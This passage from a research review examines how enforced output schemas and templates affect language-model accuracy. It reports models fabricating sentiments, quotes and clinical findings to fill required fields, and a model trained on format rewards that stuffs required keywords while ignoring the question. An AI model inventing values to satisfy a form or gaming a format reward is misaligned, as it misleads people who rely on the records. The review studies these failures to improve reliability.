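| Right answers that software could use | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The number of usable right answers hardly changed, but most of the invalid outputs, which software could have caught, became valid outputs with wrong answers. One of the three models, SmolLM2, did better with enforcement because it was so poor at producing JSON on request.

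The lack of space for working may explain much of the lost accuracy. When Ray asked for JSON without enforcing the schema, the models got 32.2% right in two-step arithmetic, but nearly all of those right answers were in outputs that broke the schema. The models may have written out their working first, which the enforced schema didn't allow.

Ray's second experiment is more striking and harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every output was valid in both conditions, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it. Of the 104 failures under enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong. In one, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

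Ray argues that the schema competes with the task for a small model's limited capacity. But Nguyen and colleagues' proof implies that enforcement should have changed little here, since the model's unenforced outputs already fitted the schema. Something else may have differed, such as the spacing or field order that the decoding software accepts, which can be stricter than the schema. Ray repeated the puzzle experiment on a second decoding program, where SmolLM2's accuracy changed, but did not repeat the calendar experiment. Until someone does, the 43.5-point drop is better evidence about one setup than about schemas in general.

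### Does a heavier template cost more?

Most of these tests used one or two fields, far fewer than a real claim form or audit report. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) gives some evidence about longer templates. GPT-4o-mini solved about 60% of a set of hard maths problems when it reasoned freely. It solved 51% when software required valid JSON but set no fields, a difference that could be due to chance. With a 1,774-character schema in the prompt, it solved 34%. GPT-4o's score fell less, from 56% to 51% and then 40%.

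The long schema also made GPT-4o-mini write more, averaging 852 tokens compared with 752 when it reasoned freely, so shorter output can't explain that loss. *Capacity, Not Format* attributes it to redundant fields, which presumably used up text without helping the model solve the problem. Both models are old, and the newer closed models that Lee and colleagues tested may handle long schemas better, but that test used only two fields.

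Nesting can cause errors of its own. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) describes a task in which the model receives complete records and explicit rules for grouping them, so it only has to decide where each record goes. Models still put whole records in the wrong group or at the wrong level of the structure. A similar error would be filing an accurate $480 travel claim under the wrong department. Sorting the records beforehand greatly reduced the grouping errors. Having the model write each record with its full path, instead of nesting the records, greatly reduced the level errors. With both changes, every output in the main validation tests was correct.

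*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested format and task together by attaching formatting rules from IFEval to ordinary questions. Its most dramatic result, a fall in o4-mini's accuracy on the school maths test GSM8K from 93% to 27%, is a misleading comparison. The 93% is an average over single trivia, multiple-choice and maths questions with no formatting rule, while the 27% is for sets of three maths problems with a rule. With a rule, o4-mini scored 86% on single maths problems and 54% on sets of five. If formatting simply used up the model's capacity, five problems should have been harder than three.

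There is better evidence for the opposite effect, that solving a problem makes models worse at following formatting rules. Adding one maths problem lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with the formatting rules from 89.3% to 78.5%. Rules about the end of the answer, such as a required closing phrase, seemed to suffer most, though Mittal had only six prompts for each type of rule. A prompt that stated the rule prominently at the top and ended with a reminder raised compliance to 91.5%, and to between 90 and 100% across all the models and tasks. That prompt also left out the essay or other writing task that came with the original rule, so part of the improvement may be because the model had less to do.

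A template usually imposes several requirements at once. When Mittal combined five rules, o4-mini followed all of them only 47.5% of the time, compared with 99.0% for a single rule. The reminder was unreliable when rules were combined, changing compliance by anywhere from −20 to +25 points depending on the combination. Each of those figures comes from only ten prompts.

### Why the order of the fields can matter

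Most language models write each field from the text before it, so a template that puts the answer field first makes the model answer before it has written any working. In the travel claim, a model that begins with "Approve; pay $570" is likely to then justify $570.

There is also a theoretical reason to let models write out their reasoning. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no reasoning text, can solve only a limited class of problems, roughly those that take a fixed number of sequential steps however long the input is.

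A direct test would keep both fields but swap their order. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) uses such a pair of templates for maths problems. One puts the reasoning before the number, and the other, labelled adversarial, puts the number first. However, the paper studies diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right, so an answer that appears first on the page may not be the first part the model settled.

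For ordinary models, the available evidence is less direct because it compares having space for working with having none:

- In *Capacity, Not Format*, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on hard maths collapsed to 10% when it had to answer through a forced function call. In practice it filled in the arguments of the call without writing any reasoning.
- In a small experiment with four models, Ray got 26.8% right answers with an enforced answer field alone and 36.5% with a field for the rationale as well.
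- On logic puzzles, Nemotron3-Nano's free-form answers began with a table that it filled in before working through the clues, and the early mistakes spread. A JSON template with the reasoning field first raised its accuracy by about 8 points in Lee and colleagues' test.

The Nemotron result shows that a template can improve reasoning if it stops a model from committing to an answer too early. But putting the reasoning first doesn't remove the format tax. Lee and colleagues' templates all did this, and most of the open models still lost accuracy.

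Moving the decision to the end of the travel template wouldn't be enough either, because the first field is "Rule applied" and choosing the rule is the hard part. A better order might put the booking date, the conference list and the relevant clauses before the rule. None of these studies tested such a template. The order should matter less for a model that writes a reasoning trace before it fills in the template, since it can choose the rule in the trace.

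### Writing first and formatting afterwards

If the trouble comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, the obvious remedy is to separate them. Lee and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with the open models:

| Method | Comparisons significantly better than formatting in one pass | Significantly worse | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer freely, then reformat in a second call | 42 of 72 | 2 | +6.8 points |
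| Write a hidden reasoning trace, then fill the template | 43 of 72 | 11 | +9.2 points |

Reformatting the answer in a second call and using reasoning traces both recovered most of the lost accuracy, but adding examples or a description of the schema to the prompt did not. The second call is safer but roughly doubles the number of tokens. For GPT-5-nano, it cut the loss in writing quality from 4.8 points to 1.5. Reasoning traces gave larger gains, but they worsened performance on some logic puzzles and didn't restore the quality of writing in LaTeX.

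In several cases, the second call scored higher than the free-form answers it reformatted, by as much as 8 points for Olmo3.1-32B on science questions. Reformatting alone shouldn't improve finished reasoning, so the second call may have corrected some answers or stated them more clearly. Because it can change an answer, its output needs checking.

A version that needs less computation does both in one call. The model writes freely, and the software enforces the format only once the model reaches the final answer. This method, labeled "working first" in the table of Nguyen and colleagues' results, added fewer than 15 tokens. Several of those researchers also developed it, so an independent comparison would be useful.

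None of these methods lets the model do reasoning it couldn't do otherwise. If it overlooks the $160 limit when writing freely, the second call will put the incorrect $570 into a correctly formatted template.

### Several documents and a strict template together

The travel claim combines a template with several documents. Lee and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, Ray and Mittal all varied the format or how they imposed it, but none also varied the number of documents. Their results therefore can't show whether a template harms reasoning more when the model also has to work out which document takes precedence.

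A test of this would need four conditions. The model would get the travel rules either as one merged policy or as separate documents A, B and C, and would answer either freely or in the template. Suppose accuracy is 90% with the merged policy and free answers, splitting the rules alone lowers it by 10 points, and the template alone lowers it by 5. If the two effects add up, accuracy with both should be 75%. A result well below that would mean the template lowers accuracy more when the rules are split across documents.

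There is some reason to expect a template to make reasoning worse. Rodionov and colleagues found that models reason less when a prompt contains irrelevant text, and Lee and colleagues found that templates usually shorten what models write. If both effects reduce the same checking, a model could lose the step in which it would have noticed the amendment. But the effects could also overlap, since the template can't remove a check that the long prompt has already made the model skip. Models that lose almost no accuracy to a required format on short problems may still lose some with four documents in the prompt.

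## What do models write when the documents lack what a field demands?

When a template requires a value that the documents don't contain, many models make one up, and a few refuse to fill in the template. The outcome depends on the model, the type of field, and whether the template allows the model to indicate that the value is missing.

Suppose document C, the conference list, is missing from the travel claim, and the template has a required field, "Is the hotel on the conference list?", that accepts only "yes" or "no". Nobody can tell from the other documents, and the truthful reply, that the list is missing, would break the format. "Yes" leads to a payment of $570 and "no" to $480, so an invented answer can make the payment wrong by $90.

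A developer can avoid the conflict by adding an *escape value*, a permitted entry such as "insufficient evidence" or null (JSON's marker for an empty value), so the model can fill the field without inventing anything. OpenAI's structured outputs make every field required, so OpenAI advises developers to allow null where a field should be optional. It also warns that the model always tries to follow the schema and may hallucinate if the input is unrelated to the schema.

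Under the JSON Schema standard, a field with a list of permitted values can be null only if that list includes null. In one of OpenAI's examples, the field for the temperature unit accepts text or null, but its list contains only F and C, so null would be invalid under the standard.

Sometimes the instructions call for an invented value. In *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, the prompt includes rules for filling a required field when the value is missing. If the schema has no default, the model must fill a closed-list field with the first permitted value. Under that rule, it would enter "yes" in the travel template just because it comes before "no". Free-text fields get hash marks, which a reader can at least recognize as a placeholder.

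### One unanswerable question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked thirteen models about things the input didn't contain. In the main test, each of 40 invented social media posts came with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The model had to describe how people were reacting. Usman kept the post and the question the same and changed only the format of the answer:

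- **Free text:** two to four sentences, in which the model could say that it had no replies to go on.
- **Schema with escape values:** JSON in which every field also accepted "insufficient_evidence" or null.
- **Schema with required fields only:** JSON with a closed list for the sentiment, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

The table shows how often each model invented content. Most figures come from 40 trials.

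| Model | Free text | Schema with escape values | Required fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused 39 of 53 times) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused 40 of 40 times) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
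| Five other open models | 95–100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 changed the most. It invented a reaction in one of 40 trials when writing free text, but in every trial when the fields were required. For example, it called opinion "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. Nine open models also reached 100% with required fields, bringing the total to ten of the thirteen models.

Usman's conclusion that the form itself causes hallucination fits GPT-5.5, but most of the other models already invented reactions in free text. Averaged over all thirteen models, the rate of invented reactions rose from 75% in free text to 85% with required fields. Without GPT-5.5, it rose only from 81% to 84%. Haiku invented reactions in more than half of its free-text answers but in none when it had to fill in the strictest template.

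The comparison with free text is also inexact because a program scored the JSON, while a model judge scored the free text. A second judge agreed with the first on 93% of answers, but many of those agreements could be due to chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The 100% figures mostly measure whether models follow the format. If a closed list has no escape value, a model must either pick a value, which counts as invented, or break the format. GPT-5.5 invented values 0% of the time when escape values were available, which shows that it could recognize missing evidence.

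PhantomFill, by one independent researcher, covers only two kinds of invented input, both in English. Usman also accessed the four commercial models through their makers' coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. Usman argues that these instructions would make the effect look smaller, but they could also make a model follow formats more strictly.

The engagement counts may make models more likely to guess. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents received either part of the data they had asked for or a denial with the same structure. They invented content in 35.2% of cases with partial data and 16.0% with a denial. A post that shows 12,400 likes is also partial data, so models might invent less if the input included none of the data.

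### Closed lists get invented values

PhantomFill's other test used 20 customer support tickets. Each gave details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but in place of the customer's message was a note that nobody had transcribed the call. With required fields only, GPT-5.5 again invented something in every trial, though not in every field:

| Required field | Type | Invented by GPT-5.5 |
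|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | Closed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Free text | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5.5 wrote a disclaimer such as "no quote available" in the quote field. The sentiment field had no room for a disclaimer, so the model entered "frustrated" for a customer with a high-priority ticket and three earlier contacts. A person might make the same guess, but the finished record doesn't mark it as a guess. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that GPT-5.5 "quotes customers it never heard".

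A disclaimer in one field doesn't correct an invented value in another. A program that counts frustrated customers reads only the sentiment field, so it misses the disclaimer beside it. In the travel template, a model can note under "Rule applied" that the conference list is missing, but it can't add that note to a "confidence" field limited to low, medium or high.

### Do models use an escape value when they have one?

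How often models invent content ranges from never to nearly always. On the social media posts, GPT-5.5 invented nothing when the schema had escape values, and Opus invented content in 9% of trials. Gemma 4 26B invented content in 60% of trials with the schema, down from 88% in free text, so the table doesn't quite support Usman's statement that all nine open models ignored the escape values. The smaller Gemma 4 e4B did worse with the schema than without it, at 92% compared with 65%.

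Usman then used constrained decoding to rule out replies in prose and ran five open models 40 times each, with the escape values still permitted. Every answer contained invented content, and no model ever used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. Usman reports 203 trials in the text, but the results table covers 200.

The models did report insufficient evidence 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. In a typical case, the model called the reaction "positive", listed three themes, made up a quote and then entered "insufficient_evidence" for controversy. So the software wasn't preventing the models from writing that entry.

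A model that has already written "positive" is likely to continue with themes and a quote to match, which would explain part of the pattern. Usman's interpretation, that the models decline to use the escape value when it would leave them without an answer, is less simple and assumes a motive that the outputs can't show.

Small models do use escape values in other settings. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) gave three Qwen3 models a user's request and a list of ten tools. Constrained decoding limited their answers to the ten tool names and "None". In 200 of the 400 cases, no tool was suitable, so the right answer was "None". The models chose it in 36 to 64% of those 200 cases, depending on the model and whether the request was in English or Korean.

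The prompts may explain much of the difference from PhantomFill. Janghoon Lee's prompt included an instruction to answer "None" if no tool was suitable and, when none was, two examples with that answer. A schema that merely permits an escape value gives the model much less help.

Even with that help, enforcing the list made the models use "None" less. These are the results for English requests with no suitable tool:

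| Model | Correct "None" without enforcement | Correct "None" with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77.0% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0% | 48.2% |

In Korean, the 1.7B model lost 24.5 points, and the other two hardly changed. When a tool was suitable, enforcement helped all three models choose it in both languages. Enforcement therefore made the models more likely to name a tool, whether or not they needed one.

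This may happen because, as in the earlier "Approve in full" example, the software blocks the words that would normally begin an honest answer. In an unplanned analysis, Janghoon Lee found that the loss stayed flat until the blocked tokens held about half of the model's probability for the first token, then rose steeply. The largest of these models has 4 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to leading commercial systems.

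### When an instruction conflicts with the schema

A developer might instead tell the model not to guess. Usman added an instruction that told the model not to infer sentiment and to say when it had no data on reactions. In an earlier version of the task, this cut invented content in free text from 39% to 4%.

When every field was required, the instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested: GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both versions of Gemma. Phi-4 went from 100% to 0% by returning null in every field, although the fields didn't permit it. Opus rarely invented content with or without the instruction.

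The four models had received two conflicting instructions, and they followed the schema. Explaining why models usually follow the format requires looking partly at how they were trained. The test had only ten trials per model, and ten inventions in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%, so the other instruction could have had a modest effect that the test missed.

A team that tests its instruction in free text and later adds a strict schema may lose the protection without noticing. The team would need to repeat the test with the final schema.

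### Refusing to fill in the template

The Claude models sometimes refused to use the format instead. Haiku 4.5 did so in all 40 trials with the social media posts, explaining in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields honestly. Sonnet 4.6 invented the crowd's reaction in 90% of trials but refused to describe the silent customer in all 20 trials. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the Claude models weren't refusing forms in general.

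Usman suggests that models may learn from safety training that attributing invented words to one person is harmful, while describing a crowd is ordinary summary. The ticket template also required a word-for-word quote, which makes the invention more obvious. Either way, a developer can't assume that a model that refuses to fill one template will refuse to fill another.

A model that refuses in prose avoids inventing content, but a program expecting JSON treats the explanation as an error. On the social media posts, only GPT-5.5 with escape values avoided both invented content and broken formats. Constrained decoding would prevent Haiku's refusals, but Usman didn't test what Haiku would write instead.

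On the tickets, Opus returned valid JSON in a format of its own, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. This still broke the required schema, but a developer could write a program to recognize it.

Developers can build that option into the schema. In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complained that an email field contained something other than an email address. One respondent recommended letting the model choose between two structures, the normal record and one labelled "insufficient_info". The software can then distinguish a missing answer from a real one, provided the model chooses correctly.

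### Invented entries in clinical notes

Invented entries also appear in real working documents, especially clinical notes. *AI scribes* are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note, usually under standard headings. Ontario's auditor general reported on 20 of them in 2026, using simulated conversations between doctors and patients. Nine of the 20 fabricated information, such as therapy referrals or blood test orders that nobody had mentioned, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). This is a count of products, so it doesn't measure how many notes were wrong. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) adds that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025.

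Doctors and other staff have seen similar errors with real patients. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in outpatient clinics, 47% of surveyed staff reported hallucinations, and a fifth of those said they were frequent. The hallucinations included medications, drug allergies, weight, blood pressure and smoking status that nobody had discussed. Clinical notes routinely have a field for each of these, so the errors are consistent with models filling empty fields. But the trial didn't compare notes with and without a template, so the template may not be the cause.

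Studies that count errors in the notes themselves find lower rates. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues checked 12,999 sentences and found 1.47% were hallucinated. They judged 44% of those serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. If each sentence's chance of being hallucinated were independent of the others, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination.

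Two other studies found far fewer affected documents. In 50 notes, Song and colleagues (2025) found one invention, a description of procedures that had never happened. Grolleau and colleagues (2026) found hallucinations in two of 100 summaries. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* reports both results and shows that omissions were more common, at 6 in 50 notes and 25 in 100 summaries. The studies used different models and tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict.

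Grading instructions and prompts may also differ on what counts as an invention. Suppose a doctor says "heart sounds clear" and the model writes "no murmurs". The grading instructions in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) accept this as conventional phrasing. The prompt in *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026) bans adding normal examination findings and tells the model to write "No information provided" under any heading that the conversation doesn't cover.

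*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) defends the looser approach, arguing that a clinical note interprets a consultation instead of transcribing it. That argument is reasonable when the doctor examined the heart and described the result informally, but it can't justify writing "no murmurs" if the doctor never listened to the heart.

### "No" or "not documented"?

A negative entry can be invented too. If a patient's record never mentions memory or thinking, entering "no" for cognitive impairment reports a finding that the record doesn't contain. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, studied this problem in real hospital discharge summaries. The template had 17 fields, such as kidney injury and cognitive impairment, and each accepted "yes", "no" or "not_documented". Murin compared the answers from three prompts that used the same definitions but different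 wording.

On 6,500 summaries, GPT-5.4-nano's answers to the three prompts disagreed 24,523 times:

| Type of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| "No" with one prompt, "not_documented" with another | 68.6% |
| "Yes" with one prompt, "not_documented" with another | 29.4% |
| "Yes" with one prompt, "no" with another | 1.9% |

In most fields, the model's most common answer was the escape value, "not documented". But when a record didn't mention something, the wording of the prompt often determined whether the model answered "not documented" or "no". Murin had no human answers for comparison, so the study can't show which prompt gave the right answers or how many entries the model invented.

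The choice of model mattered even more. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-nano agreed poorly on a sample of 1,500 summaries, where kappa was typically 0.32 to 0.43. When Murin merged "no" with "not_documented", kappa rose to about 0.7. The two models therefore agreed fairly well on whether a record described a condition as present, but much less on whether it ruled the condition out. Neither model used extended reasoning, which might have helped them apply the definitions.

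### Résumés and research records

Job applications create similar pressure, because a job description lists qualifications that the applicant may not have. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026), researchers had a model tailor résumés to job descriptions. With no safeguards, 58 of 60 outputs contained at least one unsupported claim, and the average was 6.8 such claims per output. Of the unsupported claims, 58% were new, while others were altered versions of true claims. Because a résumé is also meant to persuade, this rate is weak evidence about forms that only record facts.

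In *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026), a model filled in 53 fields for each abstract of a case report on sarcoma, a type of cancer. When an abstract lacked the information, the model could enter "unknown" for a number or leave a list of categories empty. It had to support every other answer with a quotation that software could find in the abstract. After three failed attempts, the software left the field out and logged the error, so that failed extractions weren't confused with missing information. But the software checked only that the quotation existed, so a model could still quote a real sentence that didn't support its answer.

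## Does training teach form and a confident tone more readily than correct use of the rule?

Training probably teaches form and a confident tone more readily than correct use of the rule. A few examples are enough to teach a format, and a simple program can check it. Teaching a model to apply a rule correctly takes examples or scores that depend on the right answer. Researchers have tested this mostly on chat answers, maths and general knowledge, and a few have tested it on required formats. Extending their results to cases with several documents is an inference.

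Companies train a model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. In *fine-tuning*, it trains on example prompts paired with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from people, a program, or a *reward model*, which is a model trained to score outputs.

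### What models learn from examples

An early clue came from examples in prompts, which involve no training. A user can show a model several solved cases, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", and ask it to label a new one. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 such examples but replaced the correct labels with random ones. They tested six language models, including GPT-3, on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions.

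Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences had a larger effect, lowering several models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. The examples seemed mostly to indicate what kind of text to expect and which labels to choose from.

Wrong examples can still do harm. Pretraining already teaches a model what a positive review looks like, so the examples only have to indicate the task. It doesn't teach the model that a particular company pays $160 a night for a hotel. Even on familiar tasks, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong. All of these models date from 2022 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

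Newer reasoning models can also copy an idea from an example without adapting it. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model that was given a worked problem about splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model then reused this idea on a problem about divisibility by 22, which the paper treats as a mistake.

The example is weaker than it looks, because the borrowed step is correct if the number uses each of the eight digits once. The digits total 36, and the only possible split that passes the test for divisibility by 11 is 18 for the digits in odd positions and 18 for those in even positions. The paper says the model also ignored the requirement that the last digit be even, which would be a real error.

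#### The idea that fine-tuning mostly teaches style

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the *Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people. If this is right, a company can easily teach a model to fill in a travel template, but teaching it to handle amendments and exceptions will be much harder.

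"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning a model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 examples, which had varied prompts but answers in the same helpful-assistant style. People then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of commercial systems. They rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Bard's in 58%. Adding 30 example conversations greatly improved the model's ability to hold a conversation.

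The experiment shows that a small number of examples can produce answers people like, but it doesn't show that those answers are correct. Other researchers have objected to the hypothesis itself. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that the early studies show only that superficial methods work to some degree, not how much of the later training is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" are too vague to settle the argument. For example, it is unclear whether choosing between a policy and its amendment counts as knowledge, a capability or a format.

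#### Copying a stronger model's style

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) shows the gap between style and accuracy more clearly because it measured both. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of questions. About 70 paid raters then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

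On tests with known answers in general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitation models did no better than before the training, and sometimes did worse. In one case, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explained the difference between two machine-learning methods with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was entirely wrong.

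Fine-tuning can also teach substance if the examples cover the task closely enough. In the same study, Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one kind of factual question, and its accuracy on that kind of question rose sharply, approaching ChatGPT's. A company with thousands of correctly decided travel claims might get a similar benefit, though answering factual questions is different from applying exceptions to a rule.

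#### What reasoning examples teach

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, looked at training on long reasoning traces. They took 4,618 correct traces from one model, damaged them in different ways, and fine-tuned another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on each version. These are its average scores on four maths tests:

| Training examples | Average score |
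|---|---|
| No extra training | 54.2% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Correct traces with half the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| Correct traces with every digit replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Correct traces with all the steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Correct traces with 67% of the steps deleted | 53.5% |

The published table gives 56.7% for the model without extra training, but its four scores average 54.2%, the figure used elsewhere in the paper.

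Training on reasoning traces that reached wrong answers still produced about three-quarters of the improvement, while shuffling the steps removed most of it. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning, meaning how one step follows from another, including going back to fix a mistake, matters more than its content. A template's headings are a very different kind of structure, so the study doesn't show that layout teaches reasoning.

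The model trained on traces with 67% of the steps missing learned the style of careful reasoning but became no more accurate. It used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" 45 times as often as before the training, and its answers were nine times as long. In a travel claim, a reasoning field full of such words would be poor evidence that the model had checked the amendment.

The results for wrong answers have the same limit as the film-review experiment. Qwen2.5 had already learned a lot of maths, so it may have needed only a pattern for using it. Half-wrong examples could do more harm if they were the model's only source for a rule.

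### What happens when a program rewards the form

Reinforcement learning gives a more direct reason to expect well-formed wrong answers. In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a program scores each one. Training then raises the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average.

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to the travel claim. Four are badly formatted, eight are valid templates with the wrong payment of $570, and four are valid templates with the correct payment of $480. If the program checks only the format, all 12 valid templates get the same score. Training will make the badly formatted answers rarer, but the score doesn't favour $480 over $570. If the two kinds of valid answer keep their current proportions, two-thirds of the model's answers will eventually be well-formed and wrong, up from half.

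Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReFF*, found much the same pattern on a real task. They trained LLaMA3 to follow format instructions when splitting captions into segments, and scored the quality of its answers with F1, which penalizes both wrong and missed segments.

| Training | Outputs in the right format | Quality of the answers (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.6% | 47.3 |
| Rewards for format only | 95.0% | 46.4 |
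| Rewards for format, plus examples with correct answers | 75.5% | 61.6 |

On a caption-splitting task, rewarding the format fixed the format but left quality about the same. Quality rose only when the training also included correct answers. This is the closest test of the idea that training can teach a template without teaching the task, though splitting captions involves no exceptions or conflicting documents. The results also show that the same training method can improve both format and quality.

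#### When the model follows the format and ignores the question

Format rewards can also make answers worse. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models on instructions that a program can check, such as using a certain word five times. They also wrote IFBench, a test with 58 types of instruction that don't appear in IFEval.

The table shows results for a model with 8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare the general quality of answers, GSM8K tests school maths, and MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects.

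| Test | Before | After rewards for checkable instructions |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The model got much better at following checkable instructions, but the score for its general answers fell by about a third. In one extreme case, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit, and required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, and certain words such as "shoulder" and "interview". The model repeated the required words in bold over and over and didn't mention flowers or prices.

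Most of the loss was on the test that uses a model judge. Scores on maths and general knowledge, which have definite answers, fell by only one or two points. The training therefore seems to have changed the model's priorities, with little effect on its abilities. This suggests, though nobody has tested it, that a model handling a travel claim might still be able to find the right limit but put less effort into finding it.

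Pyatkin and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a reward model that scored whether each output was a good answer to the prompt. If V is the score for following the instructions and S is the reward model's score, an output that followed them earned:

- V + 1 if S was above 7
- V − 0.5 if S was 7 or below

With this combined reward, the AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, while IFEval fell to 86.1 and IFBench to 30. The model kept some of its skill at following instructions and most of its general quality.

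The combined reward would catch an output that just repeats keywords. It would help less with a misapplied rule, because the reward model has no answer key. If V is 1 for a valid template, the $480 and $570 answers would both earn 2 points as long as the reward model rated both favourably. The reward model would have to account for the amendment's lower limit to rate $480 above $570.

Even the skill of following a format can be narrow. Pyatkin and colleagues report that many models, including some with only 2 billion parameters, scored above 80% on IFEval. Yet GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench, which tests different instructions. Models had learned to follow the instructions in IFEval better than instructions in general. Those models are now old, and IFBench probably separates current ones less well.

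Form and accuracy can also improve together. Tripathi and colleagues tested 13 models on 600 business queries, and GPT-5 had the fewest instruction violations (660) and tied for the highest share of correct answers (88%). At least on this test, OpenAI's training didn't improve GPT-5's compliance at the expense of its accuracy.

### Do graders prefer answers that look good?

When people or models supply the scores, they often prefer good presentation, although they could in principle reward correct use of a rule. A model trained on their preferences will learn to present its answers well.

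Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, tested this with LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs of answers in which only one follows the instruction. In the most common type of hard pair, a weaker model answers the actual question while a stronger model answers a similar but different one. The stronger model's answer tends to be better written.

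| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Pairs in which the worse answer looks good |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4, told to put following the instruction first | 95.5% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4, best combination of prompts | 96.0% | 82.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

GPT-4 was usually right, even on the hard pairs, and better prompts removed more than a third of its errors on them. Some weaker judges, including ChatGPT, did worse than guessing. ChatGPT did badly partly because Zeng and colleagues had used it to select the hard pairs and thrown out the ones it usually got right.

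The $570 answer resembles the polished answer in a hard pair. It correctly answers a related question, which is what the company would have paid before the amendment. LLMBar doesn't include cases like this, so the comparison is only an analogy.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, measured more directly how model judges' overall scores relate to particular qualities of an answer. They had four model judges compare answers and give an overall score and separate scores for five qualities. Across the models they tested, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness and only 0.11 with conciseness.

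These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The correlation with correctness is still high, at 0.88, because good models tend to be good at everything. The same judge also gave all the scores, so its overall preference for an answer may have influenced how it scored the five qualities.

In a second experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by altering one high-scoring model's answers in different ways and having GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

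| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
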